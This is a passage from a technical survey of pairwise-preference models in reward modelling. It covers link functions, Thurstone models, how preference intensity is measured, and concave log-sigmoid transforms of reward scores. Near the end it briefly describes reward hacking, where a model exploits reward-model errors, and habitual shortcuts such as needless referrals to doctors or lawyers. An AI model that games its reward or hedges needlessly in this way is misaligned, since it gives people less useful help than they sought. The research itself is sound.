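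A dataset that Cattelan analyses shows how hard it can be to tell the logistic and probit links apart. Researchers showed 303 students in Vienna pairs drawn from six European universities and asked which they would prefer for a semester abroad. If "no preference" answers are split equally, as Cattelan does, London beat Barcelona 74.8% of the time and Barcelona beat Stockholm 63.5% of the time. From these rates, the logistic link predicts that London would beat Stockholm 83.8% of the time, and the probit link predicts 84.4%. The actual rate was 85.6%, with a standard error of about two percentage points, so it is compatible with both predictions.

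The choice of link still matters for reward models, even though the fits are similar. In most of these data, each option wins a reasonable share of comparisons, and in that range the two scales nearly agree. A reward model also scores pairs that differ far more, and for those pairs the link determines how large the difference is.

Nearly everyone uses the logistic link, and a paper by Hamilton and his colleagues collects more than twenty justifications for it. One is that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Another is that, once we know how often each pair met, the items' win totals contain all the information that the data hold about the scores. Only the Bradley–Terry model has this second property. This property makes the model convenient, but it gives no reason to think that annotators' noise follows a Gumbel distribution.

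### Yellott's theorem and three-way choices

Even if we knew from pairwise data that the link is logistic, we could not conclude that the noise is Gumbel. The link depends only on the distribution of the difference between two noise terms, and other noise distributions can produce the same one. The simplest is the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the left instead of the right. Yellott also cites a much more complicated example that Laha constructed in 1964.

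Choices among three options can distinguish Gumbel noise from its mirror image. Suppose *a* has strength 9, and *b* and *c* each have strength 1. Under either distribution, *a* beats each rival 90% of the time in pairs. When a person chooses from all three, Gumbel noise makes the probability of choosing *a* equal to its share of the total strength, 9/11 or 81.8%. Mirrored noise is equivalent to a race in which stronger options have slower events and the person picks the option whose event happens last, so the probability of choosing *a* is 85.3%.

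Yellott proves that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise produces both the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs and its extension to three options, in which each option's probability is its share of the total strength. The extension comes from R. Duncan Luce's Choice Axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Pairwise data generally don't determine the noise distribution, but normal noise is an exception, because a theorem Harald Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the difference between two independent terms is normal, each term is normal too.

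Yellott also asks what might have led Thurstone to Gumbel noise. He imagines someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not depend on k. Among models with independent noise for each serving, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With normal noise, the score of the best serving of each drink varies less as k increases, so the person's favourite drink is chosen more often.

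Gumbel and mirrored Gumbel noise give the same link for pairwise comparisons, so a reward model trained on pairs has the same score differences under either assumption. The two distributions give different choice probabilities only when people choose from three or more responses at once.

### Options with different amounts of noise

Case V gives every option the same amount of noise, but people may agree closely about a plain factual answer and differ widely about a joke. Thurstone's general law, which appears in full in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, allows for this. If the noise terms are uncorrelated, it becomes

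p = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where μ is an option's mean score and σ is the standard deviation of its noise. Now the same difference in means can produce different win rates. If μ(a) − μ(b) = 1, a wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, 76% when they are 1, and 64% when they are 2. The option with the higher mean still wins more than half the time.

These models can also reproduce patterns that no single link can. Suppose a, b and c have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. Then a beats b 63% of the time and b beats c 92% of the time, but a beats c only 74% of the time. In a model with one link for all pairs, a would have to beat c at least as often as b does, because a's score is higher than b's.

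Here each option has one standard deviation, which applies to all of its comparisons. If every pair could have its own noise scale, the choices would determine only the order of the scores. After we fix the zero and the unit, n options have 2n − 2 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates. Thurstone pointed out that four options are the minimum for estimating the unknowns, with six unknowns and six win rates. Testing the model takes more than four options, because four leave no spare data. He recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with slightly unequal noise to be the most useful.

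### Thurstonian models of language models' own choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted the unequal-noise model to language models' own choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, an algorithm selected the most informative ones. The fit gives each outcome a variance and a mean, which Mazeika and colleagues call the outcome's utility.

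Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities fitted larger models' choices better and that those choices contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. This is good evidence that the choices follow a consistent order, but weaker evidence about the spacing of the utilities. They note that preferences alone define a utility function only up to any increasing transformation, so the spacing has to come from the choice frequencies and the assumption of normal noise.

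The usual measure of fit does not test that assumption. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same model to 144 scenarios about education, counts a prediction as correct if it falls on the same side of 50% as the observed choices. The predicted probability exceeds 50% whenever the first option has the higher mean, so this accuracy depends only on the order of the means. Replacing the means with their cubes, or with their positions in the ranking, would not change it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that 28 fits, each for one language model and one subject area, all exceeded 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. Its main experiment compares outcomes from the top third of each ranking with those from the bottom third, which requires only the order.

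The spacing is also hard to estimate when choices are nearly unanimous. *How AI Systems Think About Education* covers all 10,296 pairs of its scenarios, with ten queries per pair. If a language model picks the same scenario all ten times, its true rate could be 99.9%, but a true rate of 90% would also give this result about 35% of the time. Under probit, these rates correspond to utility differences of 3.09 and 1.28. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, so the assumed link probably affects the spacing of their utilities more.

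Experimenters partly choose the noise scale in these studies. *How AI Systems Think About Education* used a sampling temperature of 1.0, the default. For a single prompt, the log-odds of answering A instead of B are inversely proportional to the temperature, so halving the temperature would double the log-odds. Combining answers from both orders of the outcomes adds another source of noise. A model that always answers A would choose each outcome half the time, so the fit would not distinguish it from a model that is indifferent between them.

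### Learning without a known link

Some recent work, including that of Kallus, avoids assuming a particular link.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) gives an algorithm that trains a policy, the program that selects actions, without estimating reward differences. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and has an evaluator compare the behaviour of the old and new versions. If most judgments favour the new version, it moves the policy in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer help, up to an error that depends on how well the evaluator can tell similar policies apart.

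Zhang and Ying tested the sign-based method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using artificial evaluators with either a logistic or a linear link. A rival algorithm, ZPG, which assumes a logistic link and uses it to estimate the size of each difference, did slightly better when that assumption was correct. When the true link was linear, ZPG's average return fell from 1,734 to 1,346 on HalfCheetah and from 3,079 to 2,831 on Hopper, while the sign-based method lost fewer than 50 points on each. These small losses suggest that the linear evaluator's judgments were not much less informative, so ZPG's larger losses probably came mostly from the incorrect link. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still moved in the right direction but took steps of the wrong size. The sign-based method avoids this problem, but it produces no scores to which a developer could apply a concave transform.

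Other researchers keep the scores and prove results for many links at once. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) show that a suitable network's scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. Their proof assumes that the developer knows the correct link and that this link meets certain conditions, including that log F is strictly concave. The logistic and probit links meet this condition, but the Laplace link does not, because its log F is linear below zero. They tested their theory on simulated logistic and probit choices, so the tests can't establish which link suits human annotators.

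Changing the link function would not solve the problem of units in direct preference optimisation either. Kruzhilov shows that β has the same double role for any noise distribution supported on the entire real line, including the normal.

A more flexible approach is to learn the distribution of each response's score. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a neural network to represent this distribution without fixing its shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) divides quality into a finite set of ratings and learns how probable each rating is for each response. The predicted win rate is the chance that a rating drawn for one response exceeds one drawn for the other. The distribution can have two peaks, for example when some annotators love a response and others hate it.

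Averaged over four reward-model benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter version of the rating model scores 74.2, and a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scores 68.6. The two also differ in size and training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the noise assumption. None of these experiments fits the same network to the same human comparisons under several link functions, which would be a cleaner test.

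With a more flexible model, we can also infer less about spacing from pairwise choices. In the rating model, the predicted win rate depends only on which of two ratings is higher. If we relabelled ratings of 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 10, every predicted choice would stay the same, but responses' average ratings could change order. A response that always gets a 2 has the same average as one that gets 1 or 3 with equal probability, but a much lower average after the relabelling. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds information that comparisons don't provide. Annotators label some responses as good, normal or bad, and the model is trained to place those responses' ratings in the corresponding part of the range.

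## Does a larger score difference mean a stronger preference?

If we knew the correct link function and had enough comparisons to estimate every score exactly, we could predict how often people would choose one response over another. The scores would measure discriminability, which is how reliably people pick one option over the other. They might still be a poor measure of intensity, which is how much better that option is for the person choosing. In Davidson and Marschak's example, a person chooses six cents over five as reliably as $5,000 over nothing, although far less is at stake in the first choice.

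Averaging raw scores over many prompts relies on score differences to measure strength of preference, because a gain of 2 points on one prompt then offsets a loss of 2 points on another. A model could predict every choice correctly and still get this trade-off wrong.

### Fechner's rule

In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, built a scale of sensation from people's ability to tell things apart. Two weights that someone can barely tell apart feel almost equally heavy, and Fechner counted every barely noticeable difference as an equal step on the scale. Applied to preferences, his rule implies that options are close in value if people find it hard to choose between them.

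It is reasonable to read a larger score difference as a stronger preference when people make mistakes because they misjudge value. Suppose an annotator estimates the quality of two essays on a 100-point scale, and the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are normal, the better essay wins 69% of the time when the true gap is 5 points, and 98% when it is 20. If the errors have the same spread for every pair, we can infer the relative sizes of the gaps from the win rates. *Beyond choice*, a study of measures of strength of preference, quotes a 1965 review in which Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes call the idea of a numerical scale for it "much too appealing to be abruptly dropped".

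However, the spread may well differ between prompts. If the annotator's error on a factual question has a standard deviation of only 2 points, a gap of 5 points gives a win rate of 99%. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* describes a model in which each prompt has its own noise scale. We can infer score differences from choices only in units of that noise, so we can't tell from the choices whether people care more about the essay or the factual answer.

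### Choices between improvements

Suppes wanted to measure utility differences from choices. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, imagine that Jones owns two goods and could pay to replace either with something he likes better. If he would pay at least as much for the first replacement as for the second, the first brings at least as large a gain in utility. Payments have to rise with the gain, but they need not be proportional to it. If Jones would pay $5 for one replacement and $1 for the other, we learn that the first gain is larger, but not that it is five times as large.

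They also describe an experiment that doesn't use money. A housewife receives a toaster and a waxer, and must trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, then for her the waffle iron improves on the toaster by at least as much as the blender improves on the waxer. This assumes that the value of one appliance doesn't depend on which others she has.

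Many such choices can determine the spacing of utilities for the same reason as in Debreu's theorem. Suppes and Winet assume, among other things, that some option lies halfway in utility between any two others, and prove that the utilities are then fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Six appliances are too few to meet this condition, but Suppes and Winet expect a larger set to come closer.

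Suppes later treated choice frequencies as another source of utility differences, with a higher choice probability indicating a larger difference. Baccelli and Mongin accept the exchanges as evidence about strength of preference but reject the frequencies. In an exchange, the person compares one improvement with another, whereas choice frequencies come from people who only compare options.

Baccelli and Mongin argue that a utility difference gets its meaning from the axioms used to derive it. The axioms for stochastic choice describe only choice probabilities. They can guarantee that larger utility differences go with higher choice probabilities, but we need a further assumption to conclude that larger differences represent stronger preferences. Baccelli and Mongin make the same objection to utilities derived from choices between lotteries, and they interpret those utilities as describing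 attitudes to risk.

They also find it strange to attribute strengths of preference to the people in theories of stochastic choice, who either have no stable ranking or make mistakes in acting on one. This seems right for people with no stable ranking, but less convincing for people who make mistakes, because someone who sometimes presses the wrong button can still care more about some outcomes than others. The argument about axioms is stronger, because it shows that the link between how often people choose an option and how strongly they prefer it needs its own evidence.

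### Savage's pony and bicycles

The statistician Leonard Savage gave Luce an example in which the link fails. A boy choosing between a pony and an ordinary bicycle wavers, slightly favouring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, this time slightly favouring the bicycle. But he chooses the better of the two bicycles without hesitation.

Suppose "slightly favouring" means choosing an option 52% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the pony then scores 0.08 above the ordinary bicycle, and the better bicycle scores 0.08 above the pony. The bicycles therefore differ by 0.16, so the model predicts that the boy would choose the better one only 54% of the time. If he chooses it 99% of the time, the difference should be 4.6. A steep enough link function could fit all three rates, but it would also predict a 99% choice rate for any other options separated by two 52%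 steps.

According to Baccelli and Mongin, Luce and Suppes discussed the example at length and admitted that they could not fully answer it.

A Thurstone model with shared noise can explain the boy's choices. Suppose the ordinary bicycle, the pony and the better bicycle have average values of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 for him. His enthusiasms for ponies and for bicycles vary independently from day to day, each with a standard deviation of 1. A good day for bicycles raises the value of both bicycles, so the difference between their values has a standard deviation of only 0.04. He then chooses the pony over the ordinary bicycle 51% of the time, the better bicycle over the pony 51% of the time, and the better bicycle over the ordinary one 99% of the time.

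The boy's near-certain choice between the bicycles reflects how easy they are to compare. If the pony were worth 1 more than the ordinary bicycle, which is ten times the gap between the bicycles, he would still choose the pony only 76% of the time. In reward-model data, two drafts of the same answer are like the two bicycles, while a funny poem and a sad story on the same subject are more like a bicycle and a pony.

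### A spelling error and dangerous advice

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example closer to chatbots. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously incorrect medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs. If 99% do, the Bradley–Terry score difference is 4.6 for both pairs, although the medical error matters far more than the spelling error.

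More precise measurement wouldn't solve this problem. If a version with one fewer spelling error wins 90% of comparisons, however many errors remain, then a text with ten errors scores 22 points below the fully corrected version. That is nearly five times the difference for the dangerous advice. The score difference depends on how many distinguishable steps separate two responses, so many trivial corrections can add up to a large difference.

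Some annotators may also fail to notice the medical error. If half notice it and the other half choose at random, the accurate response wins 75% of the time, and its advantage falls to 1.1 points. The score difference for the spelling correction would then be about four times as large.

### Judgments of willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers to judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. For each pair, a labeller named the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, though no money changed hands. For some pairs, the labellers rated the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Labellers reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

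The amounts look sensible in Whitfill and Slocum's examples. One labeller assigned 6.34 to a full answer about data structures when the alternative was only the error message "#NAME?". A slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" received 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one language model on the choices, using direct preference optimisation, and another on the payments. For a payment w, the second method makes this quantity small on average:

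(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

They compared each model's score differences with payments not used to train either model. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on payments. They take this result, together with the distribution of the payments, as evidence that the Bradley–Terry model captures preference intensity poorly.

The lower error is weaker evidence than it appears. A model trained to predict payments has an advantage when tested on predicting them, and mean squared error also penalises a difference in units. Suppose the true payments are 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 gets the relative sizes exactly right but has a mean squared error of 4.7, while a model that predicts 2 every time gives no information about relative sizes but has an error of only 0.7. A fairer test would first rescale each model's predictions to fit a separate set of payments,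 or check only whether larger score differences go with larger payments.

The distribution of payments doesn't test the Bradley–Terry model either. Whitfill and Slocum expected the payments to follow a logistic distribution but found them more concentrated around the centre, with thinner tails. The logistic distribution in the model describes the noise in repeated comparisons of one pair, whereas the spread of payments across pairs depends mainly on which pairs the researchers chose. If every pair in a dataset had a true score difference of exactly 1, the model could be correct and the differences would still not follow a logistic distribution.

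Measuring preference strength with payments replaces the assumption about noise with an assumption about money. Whitfill and Slocum assume that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1, while Suppes and Winet needed only the order of the payments. A dollar is also usually worth less to a richer labeller. Whitfill and Slocum reduce this problem by dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, but this also hides any real difference in how much the labellers care. A healthy labeller who prices medical advice is also guessing what it would be worth to a patient.

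### Results of training on payments

A smaller experiment by Whitfill and Slocum tests training on payments against labellers' overall preferences rather than against more payments. Labellers considered two hypothetical language models that differed on only three prompts, judged the responses to each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is the best evidence in the paper that payments contain useful information about how strong preferences are, although labellers may have tried to make their overall judgments consistent with the amounts they had just named.

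They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset with each method. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model ranked a pair of responses in the same order as the labeller. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substantive or stylistic.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
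| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments appears to shift effort from style to substance, as Whitfill and Slocum intended. However, most of the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper reports no standard errors for them. The results also depend heavily on β. At β = 0.01, the model trained on payments ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the other model 50%. At β = 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly.

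In a simulation, Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model's scores as the true values and gave the second method the exact score differences. Its mean reward was 50% higher than that from training on choices. Accurate preference intensities are therefore valuable, but the simulation can't show how accurately people report them.

### What perfect comparisons leave out

Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, we would still need information about preference intensity. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) imagine a labeller who always identifies the better response and never tires. They represent a language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering prompts. Training teaches the model which strategy to use, but the model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

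Suppose a model can't distinguish two easy questions from a hard one. A direct strategy works best on the easy questions but fails on the hard one, while a careful strategy succeeds on all three but wastes some of the reader's time. The table shows two possibilities for how much the wasted time matters.

| Strategy | Easy question 1 | Easy question 2 | Hard question | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
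| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful, if delay matters little | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Careful, if delay matters a lot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 |

The direct strategy wins on both easy questions and loses on the hard one, whether or not delay matters much. The comparisons are therefore identical in both cases, even though the best strategy depends on how much delay matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result for people who agree about every pair of responses but weight prompts differently.

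Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can be large. For any starting model and any training method that uses only such comparisons, there are utilities for which the best attainable model does better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This assumes many more prompts than the model has strategies or ways of telling prompts apart. It is a worst case, so the loss in practice could be much smaller.

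Noisy choices may help measure how strong a preference is, but only if we know how the noise is related to utility. Earlier studies found that choice frequencies can be enough when utilities are Bradley–Terry scores. Zhao and colleagues consider utilities that are strengths instead, so that choices depend only on their ratios. If the two responses to one prompt have utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and those to another have 0.09 and 0.03, the win rate is 75% for both prompts. We therefore can't learn from the choices that the first prompt matters ten times as much. Here the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. We can't determine from even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit whether utilities are scores or strengths.

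Zhao and colleagues also looked for this problem in mathematical and reasoning tasks. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google language model, compare two correct answers to each of 50 questions, where one answer backtracked to check or revise its reasoning. The model usually preferred the answer without backtracking. This fits their worry that comparing one pair at a time penalises a strategy that would help on harder problems. But the test relied on a language model's preferences and compared only correct answers, so it doesn't measure how useful backtracking is overall.

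A little information about intensity can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor by adding some numerical judgments. The number of judgments needed is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators could, for example, flag especially poor responses or say how strong a particular preference is. They could also declare a tie unless one response is much better, which works when a coarse notion of success is enough.

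### Response times

People often choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and recording their response times costs almost nothing. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and economists use to study decisions, offers an explanation. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. Let v be the average rate at which evidence builds up for the better option, and let h be the height of the threshold. If we set the noise in the evidence to 1, the probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

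p = σ(2hv)

T = (h/v)(2p − 1)

The first equation is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2hv. The same score difference can therefore come from a strong preference and a hasty decision or from a weak preference and a cautious one. Response times help distinguish these cases. If two people both choose the better option 90% of the time, but one takes four times as long on average, the slower person's evidence builds up half as fast.

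To interpret v as intensity, we have to assume that evidence builds up faster when more is at stake, but it also builds up faster when the options are easy to compare. An annotator may spot a spelling error in two seconds and need a minute to find a dangerous dose in a medical answer. From these response times, we would infer a stronger preference about the spelling.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption than the full drift-diffusion model, namely that faster choices indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator. The method ranks the comparisons in each group by response time and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to faster choices. If two comparisons have score differences d₁ and d₂, the predicted probability that the first ranks higher is σ(d₁ − d₂). The logistic function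 still influences the spacing of the scores, but it describes noise in the ranking of comparisons as well as in the choices.

On simulated data in which response times depended on utility differences, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments for each pair of responses, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Response times were a poor signal of preference strength in this test. The annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which probably obscured the relationship.

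Kaufmann and colleagues also ranked comparisons by how many annotators agreed, which raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference clear or slight raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The larger gain doesn't show that the scores measure intensity, because agreement between annotators is a choice frequency. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the right response, so a model could do well on it and still get the sizes of score differences wrong.

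### Graded preference labels

Annotators can also say directly how much better one response is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked them to choose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better", scored as 1, 2 and 3. Most pairs received labels from at least three people.

Agreement was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed widely, but filtering out disagreement is bound to raise agreement. The labels also had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' separate helpfulness ratings. Annotators gave those ratings just before comparing the responses, so some of the correlation may arise because they wanted to be consistent.

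To use the labels in training, a developer has to decide what the numbers mean. Let d be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let m be the label. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared three losses:

- **Plain:** −log σ(d), which ignores the label.
- **Margin:** −log σ(d − m), which treats each step in the label as one unit of score.
- **Scaled:** −m log σ(d), which counts a "much better" label as three ordinary choices.

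These losses give different spacings even with identical labels. Suppose training on a pair stops once the slope of its loss falls to 0.1, as in the earlier example of early stopping. A single label would then produce these score differences:

| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Margin | 3.20 | 4.20 | 5.20 |
| Scaled | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.37 |

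On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues used, the reward models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. The labels therefore contain some useful information, but RewardBench also tests only the order of the scores, so we can't use it to determine whether "much better" should mean a difference of 5.20 or 3.37. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the corresponding losses to train chatbots directly, the three Arena-Hard scores differed by at most 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error.

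Graded labels replace the assumption about noise with an assumption about how people use words. "Much better" may mean "much better than is usual for this kind of question", so the same label could describe a well-told joke and a correct diagnosis. Annotators may also say "slightly better" because they are unsure which response is better, in which case the label measures discriminability again. A developer could ask a more direct question, suggested by Suppes and Winet's exchanges, by showing an annotator two flawed answers to different prompts, one with a spelling error and one with a dangerous dose, and asking which one to correct.

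## What can a concave transform of a reward score mean?

Score differences are an uncertain guide to strength of preference, but developers apply concave functions to scores anyway, for several different reasons. Suppose a developer replaces each score r with log σ(r) and adds up the results. Scores of 0 and 4 then total −0.71, and scores of 2 and 2 total −0.25. The raw totals are both 4, so the transform breaks a tie in favour of the equal scores. The reason for preferring equal scores depends on what the sum runs over.

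### Four readings

The same calculation can support three different claims:

| What the two scores belong to | Reading | Why (2, 2) beats (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Priority to the worse off | Two points matter more to the person at 0 than to the person at 4 |
| Two equally likely responses, or two prompts | Risk aversion | A dependable model is better than one that is sometimes poor |
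| Two properties of one response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness | Joint acceptability | A very helpful answer doesn't make up for a harmful one |

In the fourth reading, the transform corrects each score before the scores are added. A developer might think that raw scores overstate improvements to responses that are already good. The log σ function rises by 0.57 as the score goes from 0 to 2, but by only 0.11 as it goes from 2 to 4. If those figures are closer to the true gains, using the transform corrects the measuring scale and implies no view about fairness or risk.

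Correction and priority are easy to confuse when the sum runs over people. If log σ(r) correctly measures how well off someone is, the sum is utilitarian. Favouring the worse off would require a second concave function on top, just as economists first convert income into well-being and then apply a prioritarian transform. A single log σ could represent either step or a mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from the formula alone.

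The difference between priority and risk aversion also matters when we decide whether to average scores before or after transforming them. Suppose a chatbot gives two users scores of 0 and 4 half the time, and 4 and 0 the other half. If we average first, each user gets 2 and the transformed scores total −0.25. If we transform first, the total is −0.71 on every occasion. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards at once, allows both orders. It recommends transforming first when the result of a single run matters most, and averaging first when the system runs many times and rewards accumulate.

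### Effects on selection and training

An increasing transform of a single score does not change which response scores highest, because it preserves the ranking. If a developer ranks responses by the sum of two scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, applying a concave transform to each score before adding them can change which response ranks first.

*DecompRL* (2026), which trains language models to write code in modules, makes a similar point about training. Let p be the share of a model's attempts at a programming problem that succeed. Some training methods maximise the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is a concave function of p. On a single problem, the same policies maximise both this chance and p. Across many problems, the objective favours progress on the hard ones. With k = 4, raising p from 10% to 20% adds 0.25 to the objective, while raising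 it from 80% to 90% adds less than 0.002. Because the concave function applies to an average over attempts, it doesn't penalise variation between attempts at the same problem.

When training includes a divergence penalty, the transform can affect the trained model even with one prompt and one reward score, because the model depends on the sizes of score differences.

The penalised objective is averaged over prompts, but its exact solution involves no trade-off between them, because the probabilities of responses to one prompt depend only on the scores for that prompt. Real networks use the same weights for all prompts and train for a limited time, so progress on one prompt can mean less progress on another. A concave transform then directs more of the training towards prompts where the responses are still poor.

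### Deriving the centred log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues derived their transform from the goal of making a model respond as the starting model would if it gave only good responses. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Neither the goal nor this definition involves inequality or risk.

We could sample from such a model by hand. Draw a response from the starting model, ask an annotator to compare it with the reference, and keep it only if it wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response among those we keep is proportional to

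π₀(y | x) p(good | x, y)

Wang and colleagues adjust the filter's strength by raising the second factor to the power 1/γ. With γ = 0.5, for example, a response would have to win two independent comparisons.

Penalised training on a transformed score u leads to probabilities proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(u(x, y) / γ). This matches the target if

exp(u / γ) = p(good | x, y)^(1/γ), and therefore u = log p(good | x, y)

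Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of beating the reference is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. This gives

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The logarithm is there to cancel the exponential in the solution to the training problem. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

Training with γ = 1 reweights responses by their odds of beating the reference if the scores are raw, and by their probability of beating it if the scores are transformed. This explains the factors of 10 and 1.01 in Wang and colleagues' example, where win rates of 99.9% and 99% are almost equal as probabilities but correspond to odds of 999 and 99.

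### Combining two properties

For several properties, Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores, each with its own reference:

u(x, y) = log σ(r₁(x, y) − r₁_ref(x)) + log σ(r₂(x, y) − r₂_ref(x)) + …

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so if judgments of the properties are independent for any given prompt and response, the sum is the log-probability that the response is good on every property.

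Suppose one response beats its references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another beats them 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both responses, so training on the sum favours neither. The probability of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the transformed scores favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

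The independence assumption does not affect the ranking in this example. Regardless of how the judgments depend on each other, the balanced response is good on both properties at least 80% of the time, and the other at most 45%. In closer cases, the assumption can change the ranking. If one response has win rates of 70% and 70% and another has 50% and 95%, independence gives them a 49% and a 47.5% chance of being good on both. But if annotators who object to the first response's helpfulness tend not to be the ones who object to its safety, its true chance could be as low as 40%, while the second response's can't fall below 45%.

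The reference responses take the place of weights. A low reference score for harmlessness makes that property easy to satisfy, so training soon concentrates on helpfulness. When Wang and colleagues trained for harmlessness alone, they used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. Refusals aren't a useful standard for helpfulness, so for that property they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference.

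### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on two sets of comparisons from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, each with more than 40,000 examples. They fitted a reward model to each set and trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They repeated the training with different penalty weights, which let them compare models that had moved equally far from the starting model.

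The first experiments trained for one property at a time and measured the results in two ways. One used a larger reward model, fitted to the same comparisons, and counted a response as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other used a larger PaLM 2 model to compare responses directly with the starting model's. On both measures, training on transformed scores did better at every distance from the starting model. The helpfulness transform also used the 85th percentile as its reference, which gives it an advantage on the reward-model measure but not in the direct comparisons.

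The transformed scores also led to fewer responses with very low or very high scores. Wang and colleagues think that fewer very low scores suggest more even improvement, and that fewer very high scores suggest less reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model. Responses were also less likely to use two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

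Neither part of the transform worked alone in the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference score changed nothing, as expected, because a constant for each prompt cancels out of training on raw scores. Applying log σ with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw scores.

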